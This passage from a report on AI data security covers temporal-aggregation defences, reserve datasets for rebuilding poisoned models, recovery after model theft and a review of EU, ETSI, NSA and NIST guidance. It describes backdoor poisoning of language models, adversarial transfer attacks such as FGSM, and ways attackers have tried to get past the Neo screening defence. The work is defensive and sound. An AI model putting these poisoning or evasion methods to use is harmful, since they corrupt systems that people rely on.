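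The "+ 1" makes the count include both the first and last periods. If an attack began in March and ended in May, and the owner stopped collecting data in August, the attack's earliness is six months and its duration is three. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of poisoned examples, so it can hold even if an attacker adds a million.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, is similar to the voting method described earlier. The owner trains a new model every month on recent data, and the latest *k* models vote on each input. Suppose there are 24 models, each trained on a single month's data, and an attack started in the last five months. Only the five newest models could have learned from the poisoned data. If the other 19 vote 14 to 5 for the correct answer, the attacker can at most make the total 14 to 10, so the correct answer still wins.

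Wang and Feizi tested this on HuffPost news headlines from February 2012 to December 2017, with models predicting which of 41 sections each headline came from. They used the first 36 months only for training, then tested on 91,329 headlines from the remaining 35, always using models trained on earlier months. With 24 single-month models, the votes guaranteed the answer for what they call a "sizable share" of headlines against attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. They calculated these guarantees from the votes of clean models and did not run any attacks.

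The 14-month attack in the snapshot example is outside this range. Even if all 24 models agreed, an attacker who could change 14 of them would win the vote. The owner would need at least 29 monthly models to be sure of surviving such an attack, and even then the vote would be safe only on inputs where all 29 agreed.

Temporal aggregation could also make recovery faster. If an owner learns that an attack began five months ago, it can discard the five models trained since then and keep using the others while it investigates. This requires no retraining, but the remaining models won't have learned from recent data.

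#### Which date to trust

The guarantee assumes that attackers can't set the dates. Wang and Feizi suggest several dates that could be used, including when the example was uploaded to a website and when the collector first saw it. The upload date is riskier because whoever runs the website can display any date.

In split-view poisoning, for example, the list of links may date from 2021 and the attacker's image from 2023. Dating the image by the list would make it look two years older than it is. The safe choice is to use the date when the owner received the file and to record that date with the file's hash.

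### How large and how recent a reserve must be

Models usually make fewer errors with more training data, but each additional example helps less than the one before. For illustration, suppose the error rate follows this curve:

error = *c* · *n*^(−0.3)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *c* is a constant. A reserve one tenth the size of the full dataset multiplies the error by 10^0.3, or about 2. A model that got 5% of cases wrong when trained on the full dataset would get about 10% wrong when trained on this reserve. The error would be about 6% with half the full dataset and about 20% with a hundredth of it.

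The exponent of 0.3 is an assumption, and real curves vary. Wang and Feizi measured how accuracy changed when they trained a model on more months of headlines, always including the most recent month:

| Section | Latest month | Latest 6 months | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All sections** | 54.1% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| **World news** | 59.0% | 36.8% | 25.6% |
| **Politics** | 62.1% | 55.4% | 54.0% |
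| **Travel** | 52.3% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| **College** | 42.3% | 51.7% | 57.3% |

If an exponent of 0.3 had applied to all sections together, twelve times as much data would have cut the error from 46% to about 22%. Instead, the error rose by almost a percentage point. The added headlines were older, from a time when the site covered different subjects and used some of its sections differently.

More data did help with travel and college headlines. If the number of headlines in those sections also grew twelvefold, the improvement corresponds to exponents of about 0.09 and 0.12. With those exponents, a reserve one tenth the size would raise the error by roughly a quarter to a third, much less than the doubling in the first example. These estimates combine the benefit of more data with the harm from older data, so the effect of size alone may be larger.

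A model rebuilt from an old snapshot would be worse off than the models in this table, because the snapshot would not include the latest month of data. Some HuffPost sections also appeared only in certain months, so a reserve collected before a section existed would contain no examples of it, however large the reserve was.

The headlines are one case, and Wang and Feizi trained only a simple final layer on top of an existing language model. Still, the results suggest measuring the effects of a reserve's age and size separately for each class, which the owner can do before any attack by training on an old snapshot and testing on recent data. A reserve of travel headlines might last for years, while one for world news could need replacing every few months.

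For large language models, the amount of data also limits the size of the model. A tenth of the 260 billion tokens in the largest run by Souly and colleagues is 26 billion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, rather than the 13 billion that the full dataset would support.

### What to store besides the examples

A folder of clean photographs is not enough to rebuild a classifier. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) counts seven data components in an AI system, including training data, testing data, model architectures and weights (the parameters). A reserve needs most of these, along with the instructions for combining them:

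- **Labels**, with the guidelines that the labellers followed. Without these, new workers might label the same picture differently.
- **Code** for cleaning the data, training the model and running it, with the exact versions of any software it needs.
- **Settings**, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the random seeds.
- **The base model**, if the owner fine-tuned an existing one. Its publisher could withdraw or replace it.
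- **Test data**, stored separately from the training examples.
- **Hashes, signatures and provenance records** for everything above.

The owner should store the files themselves, not a list of web addresses, because the images behind such a list change or disappear.

An attacker could also have tampered with the base model or the code, so the owner needs to date and verify them as carefully as the data.

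In federated learning, the developer has no central dataset to copy, so the reserve would consist of past models and user updates. Li and colleagues describe a recovery method that keeps only selected information to reduce the memory needed.

### Where to keep it and who controls it

An intruder who gets an administrator's password can alter or delete every copy the password gives access to. At least one copy should therefore be offline, on disks or tapes that staff connect only to add or read data. Staff should also use a setting or type of media that prevents anyone from overwriting old snapshots.

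Different people should control the working data and the reserve. If one administrator can delete both, storing them in separate buildings won't protect against that person. An owner could require two people to approve any change to the reserve, and give the signing key to a third who can't access the files.

Each extra copy also gives attackers another chance to steal the data. Comiter recommends encrypting data at every stage, including in the archive, and managing access to the keys carefully. But if the owner loses the key to an encrypted reserve, the effect is the same as deleting the reserve. With secret sharing, described in the previous section, the owner can divide the key among three people so that any two can recover it and none can read the data alone.

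### The rebuild, step by step

1. **Isolate the system.** Take the suspect model out of service or limit what it can do, and save a copy for investigation. Stop all automatic training and backup jobs at once, because the next scheduled backup might delete the last clean snapshot. Then set up the rebuild on computers that the intruder could not have reached.

2. **Choose the last clean copy.** Use provenance records and the affected models to estimate when the attack began. The oldest poisoned example that the team has found only shows that the attack had started by then. If the date is uncertain, choose an older snapshot.

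3. **Verify the signatures.** Get the public key from somewhere outside the affected network, since an intruder could have replaced both the signatures and the key. Check the hash of every file. The poison might have arrived before the owner signed the files, so search for known triggers and suspicious sources as well.

4. **Retrain.** Start with new parameters, or with a base model from before the attack. Don't just continue training the poisoned model on the reserve, since the backdoor may survive. Use the original code and settings for the first run, so that any change in performance is easier to explain.

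5. **Test on data from outside the reserve.** Test examples taken from the reserve could share any poison in it. Use the separate tests for ordinary, shifted and attacked inputs described earlier, and decide in advance how much accuracy the team is willing to lose.

6. **Redeploy.** Start with a small share of users and compare the new model's answers with those of human reviewers. Before adding any newer data, block the route that the attacker used.

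*RTLGuard* (2026), which is about repairing language models that write code for designing computer chips, gives a small example of the separation in step 5. The researchers used 5,000 clean examples to prepare a "teacher" model, which then helped to retrain the poisoned model. They kept these examples separate from the 5,000 they had used to make the poison and from 100 test examples containing triggers. They also took 100 test examples from a different collection, which they used for nothing else.

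In that experiment, the clean and poisoned examples came from the same original collection, so the clean set was more like a protected backup than an independent collection. The test was also small. By the rule of three, if a repaired model passed all 100 trigger tests, the backdoor could still work about 3% of the time.

Another experiment by Souly and colleagues shows why step 6 begins with blocking the attacker's route. They took checkpoints of a model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training, and trained each on ten batches containing only poisoned data. After four of these batches, the backdoor worked well in every case. Months of clean training would not protect a rebuilt model if its owner resumed collecting data from the compromised source.

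### Rehearsal and cost

An owner doesn't know whether it can restore its reserve until it has tried. A tape may be unreadable, or the code may need software that no longer exists. Under the UK government's code of practice, developers and operators should test their recovery plans as well as write them.

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has prepared an exercise on cyberattacks against AI systems. In its scenario, an attacker uses a flaw in open-source office software to steal confidential information and blackmail several organisations, while one company has a production problem. An exercise like this can show whether managers know whom to call, but it doesn't test whether anyone can rebuild a model.

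In a technical rehearsal, the team would restore a snapshot on separate computers, train a model and compare it with the one in use. If a full rebuild costs too much, the team can train a smaller model to check that the files and code work. The team should also time each stage, because some can take days. Copying 40 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second, for example, takes almost four days at full speed.

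For text, training usually costs far more than storage. The 260 billion tokens in the example above would take up only about one terabyte. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for every token:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² calculations

A processor that completes 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 14,000 hours, or about six days if 100 processors shared the work. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per processor, the rebuild would cost about $28,000. A model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would cost 100 times as much, or $2.8 million, and take the same 100 processors about 19 months. An owner that wants to recover quickly therefore also needs to know where to get thousands of processors at short notice.

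The main cost of an independent collection may be paying people for their time. If a specialist needs two minutes to label a medical image, 10,000 images take 333 hours. At $100 an hour, that is about $33,000, and the owner has to pay again whenever the collection gets too old.

### When people ask for their data to be deleted

A reserve works best if nobody can change it, but the owner may be legally required to delete someone's personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances. Restoring an old snapshot could bring back records that the owner had promised to delete.

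The simplest solution is to leave personal data out of the reserve wherever the model can do without it. A road-sign classifier, for example, doesn't need the faces of people standing nearby.

If the model needs personal data, the owner can keep a list of deleted record numbers and remove those records whenever it restores a snapshot. The records would stay in storage until then, which may not satisfy the law. Alternatively, the owner can encrypt each person's records with a different key and destroy the key when that person asks for deletion. The records then remain in every snapshot, but nobody can read them.

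If the signed list contains a separate hash for every file, the remaining files can still be verified after one is deleted. The owner can then add a signed log entry stating which file it removed and why. Without that entry, an investigator could not tell a lawful deletion from tampering.

An attacker might also abuse deletion requests. Wang and Feizi count removing clean examples as part of a poisoning attack, because a model may change when certain examples are missing. Owners should check who is making each request and look for many requests about the same class or topic.

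The reserve also needs an end date. The UK government code says organisations should securely delete the relevant data when they retire a model. To do this, they need a list of every snapshot, including those on tapes in another building.

### The case against a reserve

Money spent on a reserve could pay for better screening instead. In *SCR* (2026), researchers used a filter to remove suspected backdoor images from three standard collections, then trained a classifier from scratch on the remaining images. Its average accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original clean data, and average attack success was below 1%. When they instead removed the same number of images from each class at random, attack success was roughly 60% or more. An owner who could count on such results would have little need for a reserve dataset that is older and smaller.

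But the collections were small, and the experiments don't show how well the filter would work against a new attack designed to get past it. The filters that Koh and colleagues tested also did well until someone designed attacks against them. With a snapshot from before the attack, the owner doesn't need to recognise the poison, but has to know roughly when it arrived.

Screening is also harder with web-scale data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews a method that uses generative models to clean poisoned examples and finds it more practical for fine-tuning data and high-risk subsets than for a whole pre-training dataset.

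Whether a reserve is worth its cost depends on how likely the owner is to need it. Suppose storage, new data and rehearsals cost $200,000 a year, and having the reserve would save $5 million after a serious attack. The reserve pays for itself if the chance of such an attack is above 4% a year. At a 6% chance, it would save $300,000 a year on average. Spending the same $200,000 on screening that cut the chance from 6% to 1% would save $250,000. These figures are invented, and few owners could estimate the real ones confidently. Hershkovitz argues that organisations responsible for critical systems should assume some poisoning will happen, which strengthens the case for having both.

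The objection is strongest for the largest language models. Their owners can store old web crawls, but those crawls may contain poison that nobody has found, and a model trained on them would lack information about more recent events. An independent collection of similar size may not be possible, because much of the available text comes from the same websites. Retraining could also occupy computers that the company needs for its next model.

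A developer of such a model could instead keep a reserve of fine-tuning data, since that dataset is much smaller and the developer can often control who writes it. The developer could use the reserve to recover if a dishonest contractor poisoned the fine-tuning data. It would help much less against poison in the pre-training data, since the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived several stages of clean training.

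## Does retraining on reserve data protect a model that has been stolen or studied?

Stealing a model does not corrupt its owner's data, but inputs designed to fool the stolen model often fool its replacement too. Training the replacement on unseen data seems to reduce this problem only slightly. Methods that deliberately make the replacement different from the stolen model have reduced it more, although they become less effective as more versions leak.

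### Why an attack on one model fools another

An attacker who has a model's parameters can work out how each pixel of an image affects the answer. One of the simplest attacks, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the model's loss:

x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

A toy model multiplies each of 100 pixel values by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. A picture of a stop sign scores 2. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.3 in whichever direction lowers the score, for a total drop of 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3. The score is now −1, so the model misclassifies the picture.

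The owner then trains a new model on different photographs, and the original picture again scores 2. The new photographs also show red octagons, so most of the weights are similar to the old ones. If 85 of the 100 weights have the same sign as in the old model, 85 of the attacker's changes lower the score and 15 raise it. The score falls by (85 − 15) × 0.03 = 2.1, which is still enough to make the model misclassify the picture. If only 75 weights had the same sign, the score would fall by 1.5 and the new model would classify the picture correctly, but the attacker could still succeed by shifting each pixel by 0.5 instead.

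Researchers call this carry-over **transfer**. It happens because both models have learned the same task, even if from different examples. Shan, Ding and colleagues warn in *Post-breach Recovery* (2022) that new training data may not be enough for this reason. In their tests on image classifiers, attacks designed on leaked models fooled those models 97.2% of the time and a replacement 86.6% of the time. The replacement had learned from the same main dataset, plus some extra images that differed between versions.

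### What unseen data adds

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, compared attackers who knew different things about a model. They trained a small neural network that classified 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, using either an exact copy of the network or a stand-in that the attacker had trained.

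An attacker who has stolen a model can use it as a stand-in for its replacement. The results therefore give a rough idea of what the owner would gain by changing the data, the model's design, or both.

| Attacker's model compared with the defender's | Equivalent choice after a theft | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy** | Keep using the stolen model | 8% |
| **Same data, same design** | Retrain on the old data | 10% |
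| **Different data, same design** | Retrain on a reserve | 15% |
| **Same data, different design** | Retrain on the old data with a new design | 16% |
| **Different data, different design** | Retrain on a reserve with a new design | 18% |

Unseen data added five percentage points when the design stayed the same and two points when the design changed. Changing the design alone helped about as much as changing the data alone. Even the best result was far below 73%, and random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

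These figures come from one small model and one simple attack, so differences of a point or two may mean nothing. The attacker's data may also have been unusually similar to the defender's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacks transferred so well partly because CIFAR-10 images are very alike.

In one paper, blurring the attacker's training images to imitate data from a different source, such as another camera, raised accuracy under attack from 18% to 20%. Blurring doesn't change the subjects, angles or backgrounds, so a source that differed in those ways might protect the model better. The paper also cites FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that succeeded in 34% to 68% of transfer tests across different models and datasets. Those rates count successful attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with the accuracy figures, but they show that a change of dataset doesn't reliably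 stop transfer.

An owner without a reserve might divide the existing data, train a model on each part, deploy one, and hold the others back until someone steals the deployed one. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models. When an attacker used a stand-in, each of the three classified only 10% to 12% of images correctly, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Some of that gap may be because a model trained on a third of the data is less accurate to begin with. The RAND team concludes that holding models back may be worthwhile only when theft is very likely.

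### Making the replacement different on purpose

Collecting new data can take too long to be a practical response to theft. One dataset used by Shan and colleagues, a set of 10,015 pictures of skin lesions, took two medical sites 20 years to gather. Their system, Neo, makes new versions of a model from the data the owner already has.

Neo adds images unrelated to the task. A classifier of animals and vehicles might learn pictures of stop signs as extra examples of "cat" in one version and of "truck" in the next. In practice, an image generator produces a different group of pictures for each label, and the owner trains each version from scratch. The added pictures shift the model's decision boundaries in ways that are hard for an attacker to predict. They reduce accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.

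The 86.6% transfer rate shows that these shifts don't stop most attacks by themselves, so Neo also screens inputs. An attack designed on a leaked model usually fits that model too well. The leaked model is almost certain of the attacker's label, while the new one is less sure. Neo runs each input through the new model and every leaked one, then calculates

Δ(x) = the maximum, over all leaked models *j*, of [ Loss(new model; x, y) − Loss(leaked model *j*; x, y) ]

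Here y is the label the new model predicts, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to y. Neo rejects the input if Δ(x) reaches a threshold, which the owner sets using ordinary inputs.

Suppose the leaked model gives the label "truck" a probability of 0.999 for an attacked image, and the new model gives it 0.40. The losses are about 0.001 and 0.916, so Δ is about 0.9. For an ordinary picture of a truck, the probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.95, which gives a Δ of about 0.02. On CIFAR-10, Δ stayed below 0.5 for ordinary images.

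#### How many leaks Neo survived

After one leak, Neo caught at least 99.3% of attacks while rejecting 5% of legitimate inputs. When the owner allowed it to reject only 1%, it still caught at least 98.9%.

An attacker who has stolen several versions can look for changes that fool all of them at once. These changes fit each version less closely, so they are harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, Δ for one type of attack fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven, and the share of attacks that Neo caught fell to 81%.

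Shan and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if no more than 20% of attacks worked. At a 20% success rate, an attacker needs five tries on average. Neo recovered from an average of 7.1 to 10.9 leaks, depending on the dataset and the attack, while rejecting 5% of legitimate inputs. If it rejected no legitimate inputs, that number fell to about four on the hardest dataset.

The screening also takes more computation with each leak. After seven leaks, processing one image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, took 91 milliseconds instead of 13. The server must also store every leaked model, so the next thief to break in gets every version at once.

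Neo's designers tried seven ways to defeat it. Some attacks first altered the leaked models, either by deleting some parameters and retraining or by trying to make the models unlearn the added pictures. These attacks reduced the number of leaks Neo could withstand by up to 1.7. Another attack deliberately used less effective changes so that they would fit the leaked models less closely. Fewer than 36% of those attempts transferred, but 37% of those that transferred got past the screening. Shan and colleagues think someone could probably design a stronger attack.

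#### Choosing versions that share fewer weaknesses

Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, tried to reduce transfer itself, again without collecting new data. Their method also adds generated images, but chooses them more carefully:

1. Train a model on the ordinary data and examine its features, the internal numbers with which it represents each image.
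2. For each class that needs protection, choose one point in this feature space, away from the real images.
3. Alter generated images until the model represents them close to that point, and give them the label of the protected class.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the real and altered images. Repeat this with other points to build a pool of candidates, 50 in the experiments.
5. After a leak, design attacks on all the leaked versions, try them on the candidates, and deploy the one that they fool least often.

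A single point pushes the decision boundary in one direction, whereas the effects of images based on several points might cancel each other out. Choosing the points at random is risky. In a simplified case with two classes and a straight boundary, two random choices have a 50% chance of falling on the same side, which leaves the two versions open to many of the same attacks.

Ding and colleagues put eight versions of a model in order and measured how often an attack designed on one fooled another. The average was 19% on CIFAR-10, 13% on skin lesions and 2% on faces. An attacker with several versions succeeded much more often. On CIFAR-10, attacks designed on the first seven versions together fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. Adding Neo's screening cut this to 22.5%.

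The 2024 experiments also tested Neo, though not independently, since three of the four researchers had worked on both systems. Neo did worse than the new method with and without screening. This suggests that more than 22.5% of attacks got past Neo by the eighth version. In the 2022 results, Neo could withstand about seven leaks on CIFAR-10 while letting through no more than 20% of attacks. That estimate may have been optimistic, though the two tests used different settings.

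The newer method takes a lot of computation because the owner has to train the whole pool. For the skin images, one pass through the data took about three minutes for an ordinary model and 4.6 hours for 50 candidates. Ding and colleagues could not test it on anything as large as ImageNet. They also say researchers should look for stronger attacks than those they tried. Neither study covers language models. Both added generated images, so they don't show whether real examples from a reserve would make the versions more different.

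### When the adversary can collect the same data

Keeping a reserve secret helps less when an attacker can gather equivalent data. In Comiter's radar example, the enemy can do this by recording its own aircraft, then train a stand-in model that learns most of what a model would learn from the reserve. In the RAND experiment, an attacker with separate data and the wrong design still cut accuracy from 73% to 18%.

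Such an attack can be much harder to use in the field. Zhang and colleagues designed coloured patches to hide a Jeep from three aerial detection models, assuming that the attacker knew everything about the models. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. When they attached printed patches to a real Jeep and filmed it from a drone, the patches confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer pick out the pattern. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

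They add that even an attack with a 99% success rate would fail once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, which might be enough to track a vehicle. That calculation treats errors in different frames as independent, but neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the real gaps between failures could be longer.

Simpler attacks may work better and don't require a stolen model. In a test of a system that identifies speakers by voice, an attack designed on a different speech model lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%. Adding static lowered it to 56%, and slightly reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. A reserve of ordinary recordings would not necessarily help against these simpler attacks, but training on recordings with many sampling rates might.

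In a radar experiment, the RAND team simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images. A model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57% to 32%. After the team retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score rose to 56%. The new data helped because they contained the trick that the adversary was using.

These physical obstacles don't protect a system that accepts digital files. Someone who has stolen a social network's content filter can alter an image on their own computer and upload it without printing anything or worrying about the camera angle. Comiter considers content filters especially exposed for this reason, and notes that the owner may see no sign of the attack because the banned image just appears on the site. The RAND results are therefore reassuring about attempts to hide vehicles from aircraft, but not about stolen content filters.

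### When a reserve helps, and why using it exposes it

Reserve data is most likely to help after a theft if it differs from the old data in a way that matters to the attack. It might come from another type of sensor or include examples of the attack. More photographs of the same objects from similar cameras would probably add little protection.

The owner can test whether the reserve helps before deploying a replacement, because they still have a copy of the stolen model. They can design attacks on that copy and try them on two replacements, one trained on the old data and one on the reserve. If the attacks fool the first replacement 85% of the time and the second 80%, the reserve has made little difference, but if they fool the second only 20% of the time, the reserve may be worth using. This applies the selection step from the 2024 method to datasets. The owner should try several kinds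 of attack, since a replacement that resists one may still fail against another.

The owner also has to know that a theft has happened. Comiter says that an intruder who only copies files may not set off any alarm, and may save the resulting attack for a critical moment. The loss of equipment is easier to notice, but he expects it to be routine in future wars, as more drones and weapons carry their models on board. If a military lost one drone a month and changed the model on the others each time, an enemy would have seven versions after seven months, which is about the number of leaks that Neo withstood on its hardest dataset. If the drones ran Neo's screening, each captured one would also contain all the earlier versions.

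A reserve starts to lose its value against theft once the owner deploys a model trained on it. If an attacker captures that model, they can design attacks on it directly instead of relying on attacks that transfer from another model, even if the reserve files are still locked away. Even an attacker who can only send queries to the model may learn something about the reserve.

The attacker also keeps the older models and can use them together with the new one. In the 2024 results on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 19% of the time when designed on one version and 75.2% of the time when designed on seven. Sharing a reserve also puts other systems at risk. If three recognition systems learn from the same reserve, capturing one gives the attacker a good stand-in for the other two.

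The files are still clean, however, so the owner can use them again to recover from poisoning or deletion. But the owner has lost a source of training data that the attacker has had no chance to study, and replacing it could take years for something like the skin-lesion collection. After a theft, an owner whose reserve is that hard to replace should first try a new design and deliberately different versions, and train on the reserve only if tests show that doing so makes the attacks much less effective.

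## What do laws, standards and government guidance ask for?

The EU's AI Act is the only general law among the main texts on protecting AI data, and its detailed rules on training data will not apply before December 2027. The other texts are voluntary or still in draft. Most tell owners to record where their data came from and to check it for poisoning. Few mention clean copies of training data, and none sets out a reserve dataset of the kind described earlier.

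### Which texts are binding

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers start on 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

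Companies will usually show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The drafting ran late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay. The standards on data quality and cybersecurity may not be ready well before the new dates.

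ETSI, another European standards body, has already published a security standard for AI, EN 304 223. It completed the text in December 2025 and announced the standard the following month (ETSI, 2026). The standard is based partly on the UK's code of practice, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* by techUK, a trade association. The UK government published that voluntary code in January 2025, intending it to become the basis of an international standard. It also promised to update the code to match that standard, according to techUK's *Government responds to call for views*.

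The ETSI standard is voluntary too, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. It lists the AI Act only as background reading, so following the standard does not by itself create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

The joint sheet that the NSA and its partners issued in May 2025 is advice, meant mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

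NIST has two relevant projects, and neither has produced a final text. The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and was published as a preliminary draft in December 2025. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. The project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

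The second project is a set of "overlays", which adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. It planned to publish a full draft by the end of June and to finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and listed the outline and an earlier concept paper but no full draft. The overlays will be optional, since organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they find useful.

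Both projects now have new names because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not changed its older documents, so a search for this guidance needs to include both terms.

### Provenance and test data

Article 10 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that learn from data. Their developers must manage the training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes recording where the data came from and how the team collected, labelled and cleaned them. Developers must also look for gaps and for biases that could cause harm. The data must be relevant, representative enough and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

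These duties would help an owner trace poisoned data to its source, but Article 10 is about data quality and does not mention attackers. An audit for errors could easily miss clean-label poison.

The Act's definition of testing data implies that they are separate from the training data, but it doesn't rule out a random split that puts one dishonest contractor's work in both sets.

Article 10 doesn't apply to general-purpose language models merely because someone could use them in a high-risk system. Their developers have separate duties, including documenting the type and origin of their training data. Most of the large poisoning experiments described earlier were on language models, so Article 10 may not cover the developers those results matter to most.

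The NSA sheet is more specific about how to handle data. It gives ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources, and log where data came from and how they moved through the system.
2. Use hashes to check that nobody has altered the data in storage or in transit.
3. Sign the original data and every revision, with signatures that should resist quantum computers.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure that isolates sensitive work.
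5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access. An AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Store data on devices with certified encryption.
8. Protect privacy, for example by masking personal details or using federated learning.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

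The sheet also tells organisations to divide their data into training, development and evaluation sets "without overlap". This advice appears in a passage on statistical bias, but keeping the sets separate would also make it harder for leaked or poisoned examples to distort a test.

The ETSI standard requires developers to keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, partly to help them respond to incidents. It also requires developers, operators and others who hold test data to protect that data from unauthorised access. Megas and colleagues add that an incident record should show when a model was trained, with what settings and on which version of the dataset. An owner could then work out which models were trained on a poisoned version.

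### Checking for poison

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on the training data. The article also covers poisoned components, such as pre-trained models, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't specify a test or an acceptable level of poisoning.

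The NSA recommends searching for anomalies and cleaning the data before every round of training or fine-tuning. It also suggests combining several different models, since poison may affect only some of them. This resembles the voting defence described earlier, but the sheet doesn't recommend training the models on separate parts of the data. Models trained on the same poisoned examples may all learn the same backdoor.

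Organisations that buy a dataset or model should consider asking for a certificate that it is free from "known compromised data". Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier could sign it honestly even if its data contained 250 poisoned documents that nobody had found.

The ETSI standard requires developers, operators and data custodians to check and clean data, and to repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The duty depends on what data they can access. A company that buys a finished model may have no training data to check, so it has to rely on the supplier.

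NIST's outline proposes automated monitoring for poisoning and other attacks, during training and while the system is in use. It also suggests setting a minimum standard for trust in the training data, and not deploying models that fall short of it. One of its two example systems screens job applicants' CVs and learns from later interviews and hires. Applicants write the CVs, so outsiders could supply part of the training data, though the employer's decisions would determine the outcomes the system learns from.

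### Backups and recovery

The joint sheet's ten practices don't include keeping a backup or reserve copy of training data. This omission is surprising because the sheet opens by defining data security to include protection from "destruction". Hashes and signatures can reveal that someone has destroyed or changed a dataset, but they can't restore it.

The sheet recommends an append-only database, which might let an owner reconstruct an older version. However, it allows owners to delete old material that is "no longer relevant", which could include the last clean version. It also doesn't recommend keeping a second copy outside the database, or specify what to train on if an audit finds damage.

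Megas and colleagues come closest to recommending a reserve. In their draft, they advise owners to keep protected, regularly tested backups of important AI assets, including "clean training datasets", validated models and configuration files. The stated aim is quick recovery from data poisoning or a compromised model. They give this the second of three priority levels for organisations securing their AI systems, and the third for those using AI in cyber defence.

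It also notes that restoring a data backup or changing passwords may not always be enough for recovery. In harder cases the owner may need to return to older software, and in the hardest, to retrain the model completely.

The draft is less consistent about checking whether backups are clean. It tells organisations that use AI for cyber defence to test dataset backups for poisoning and to look for "residual poisoning" after restoring them. For organisations securing AI systems in general, the matching entries say only that data may need changes or additions and that standard cybersecurity practices apply after restoration. A hospital restoring a diagnostic model needs the poisoning test as much as a security team does, so NIST could usefully extend that advice to everyone.

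The ETSI standard uses firmer language but doesn't mention clean training data. Operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and should be able to restore a "known good state". Developers and operators must also create, test and maintain a recovery plan. The UK code includes the same measures. An owner could comply with either document by storing only the finished model, but that copy wouldn't help if the training data had been poisoned.

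Another ETSI provision requires that training data not based on public data be present only in the training and development environments. Read literally, this seems to rule out keeping an offline reserve copy in another building. The purpose is probably to keep private data away from systems in use, so an owner could treat the copy as part of the protected development environment, although the standard doesn't explicitly allow this.

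The outline of NIST's overlays doesn't list any controls for backup or recovery, though NIST says the list is incomplete. NIST also assumes that the organisation already follows its standard controls for systems of moderate importance, which include backups and tests of contingency plans. But those controls cover information systems in general and don't specify how many old versions of a training set to keep.

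The AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust, but doesn't require them. Developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, but the Act doesn't require them to keep the dataset for that long. A company could therefore still have a full description of its training data long after losing the data.

### US defence rules

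The NSA is part of the US Defense Department, so the joint sheet is partly defence guidance. The department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing of these weapons, and further testing if machine learning changes how a weapon operates. This testing could help catch damage from poisoned updates, but the table below leaves the directive out because it covers how weapons perform, not how to store or screen datasets.

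The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the department to write a policy on the cybersecurity of its AI systems within 180 days. Rules on poisoned training data would fit better in that policy than in the weapons directive. It is unclear whether the department has published the policy, or whether it covers backups. The Air Force's planned "golden record" of training data is a separate project.

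### How the texts compare

"Required" in this table means that the text words something as a requirement, even if the text is a voluntary standard. "Unclear" marks a point to confirm in the full text before relying on it.

| Text and status | Provenance | Separate test data | Poisoning checks | Stored clean copies | Rehearsed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
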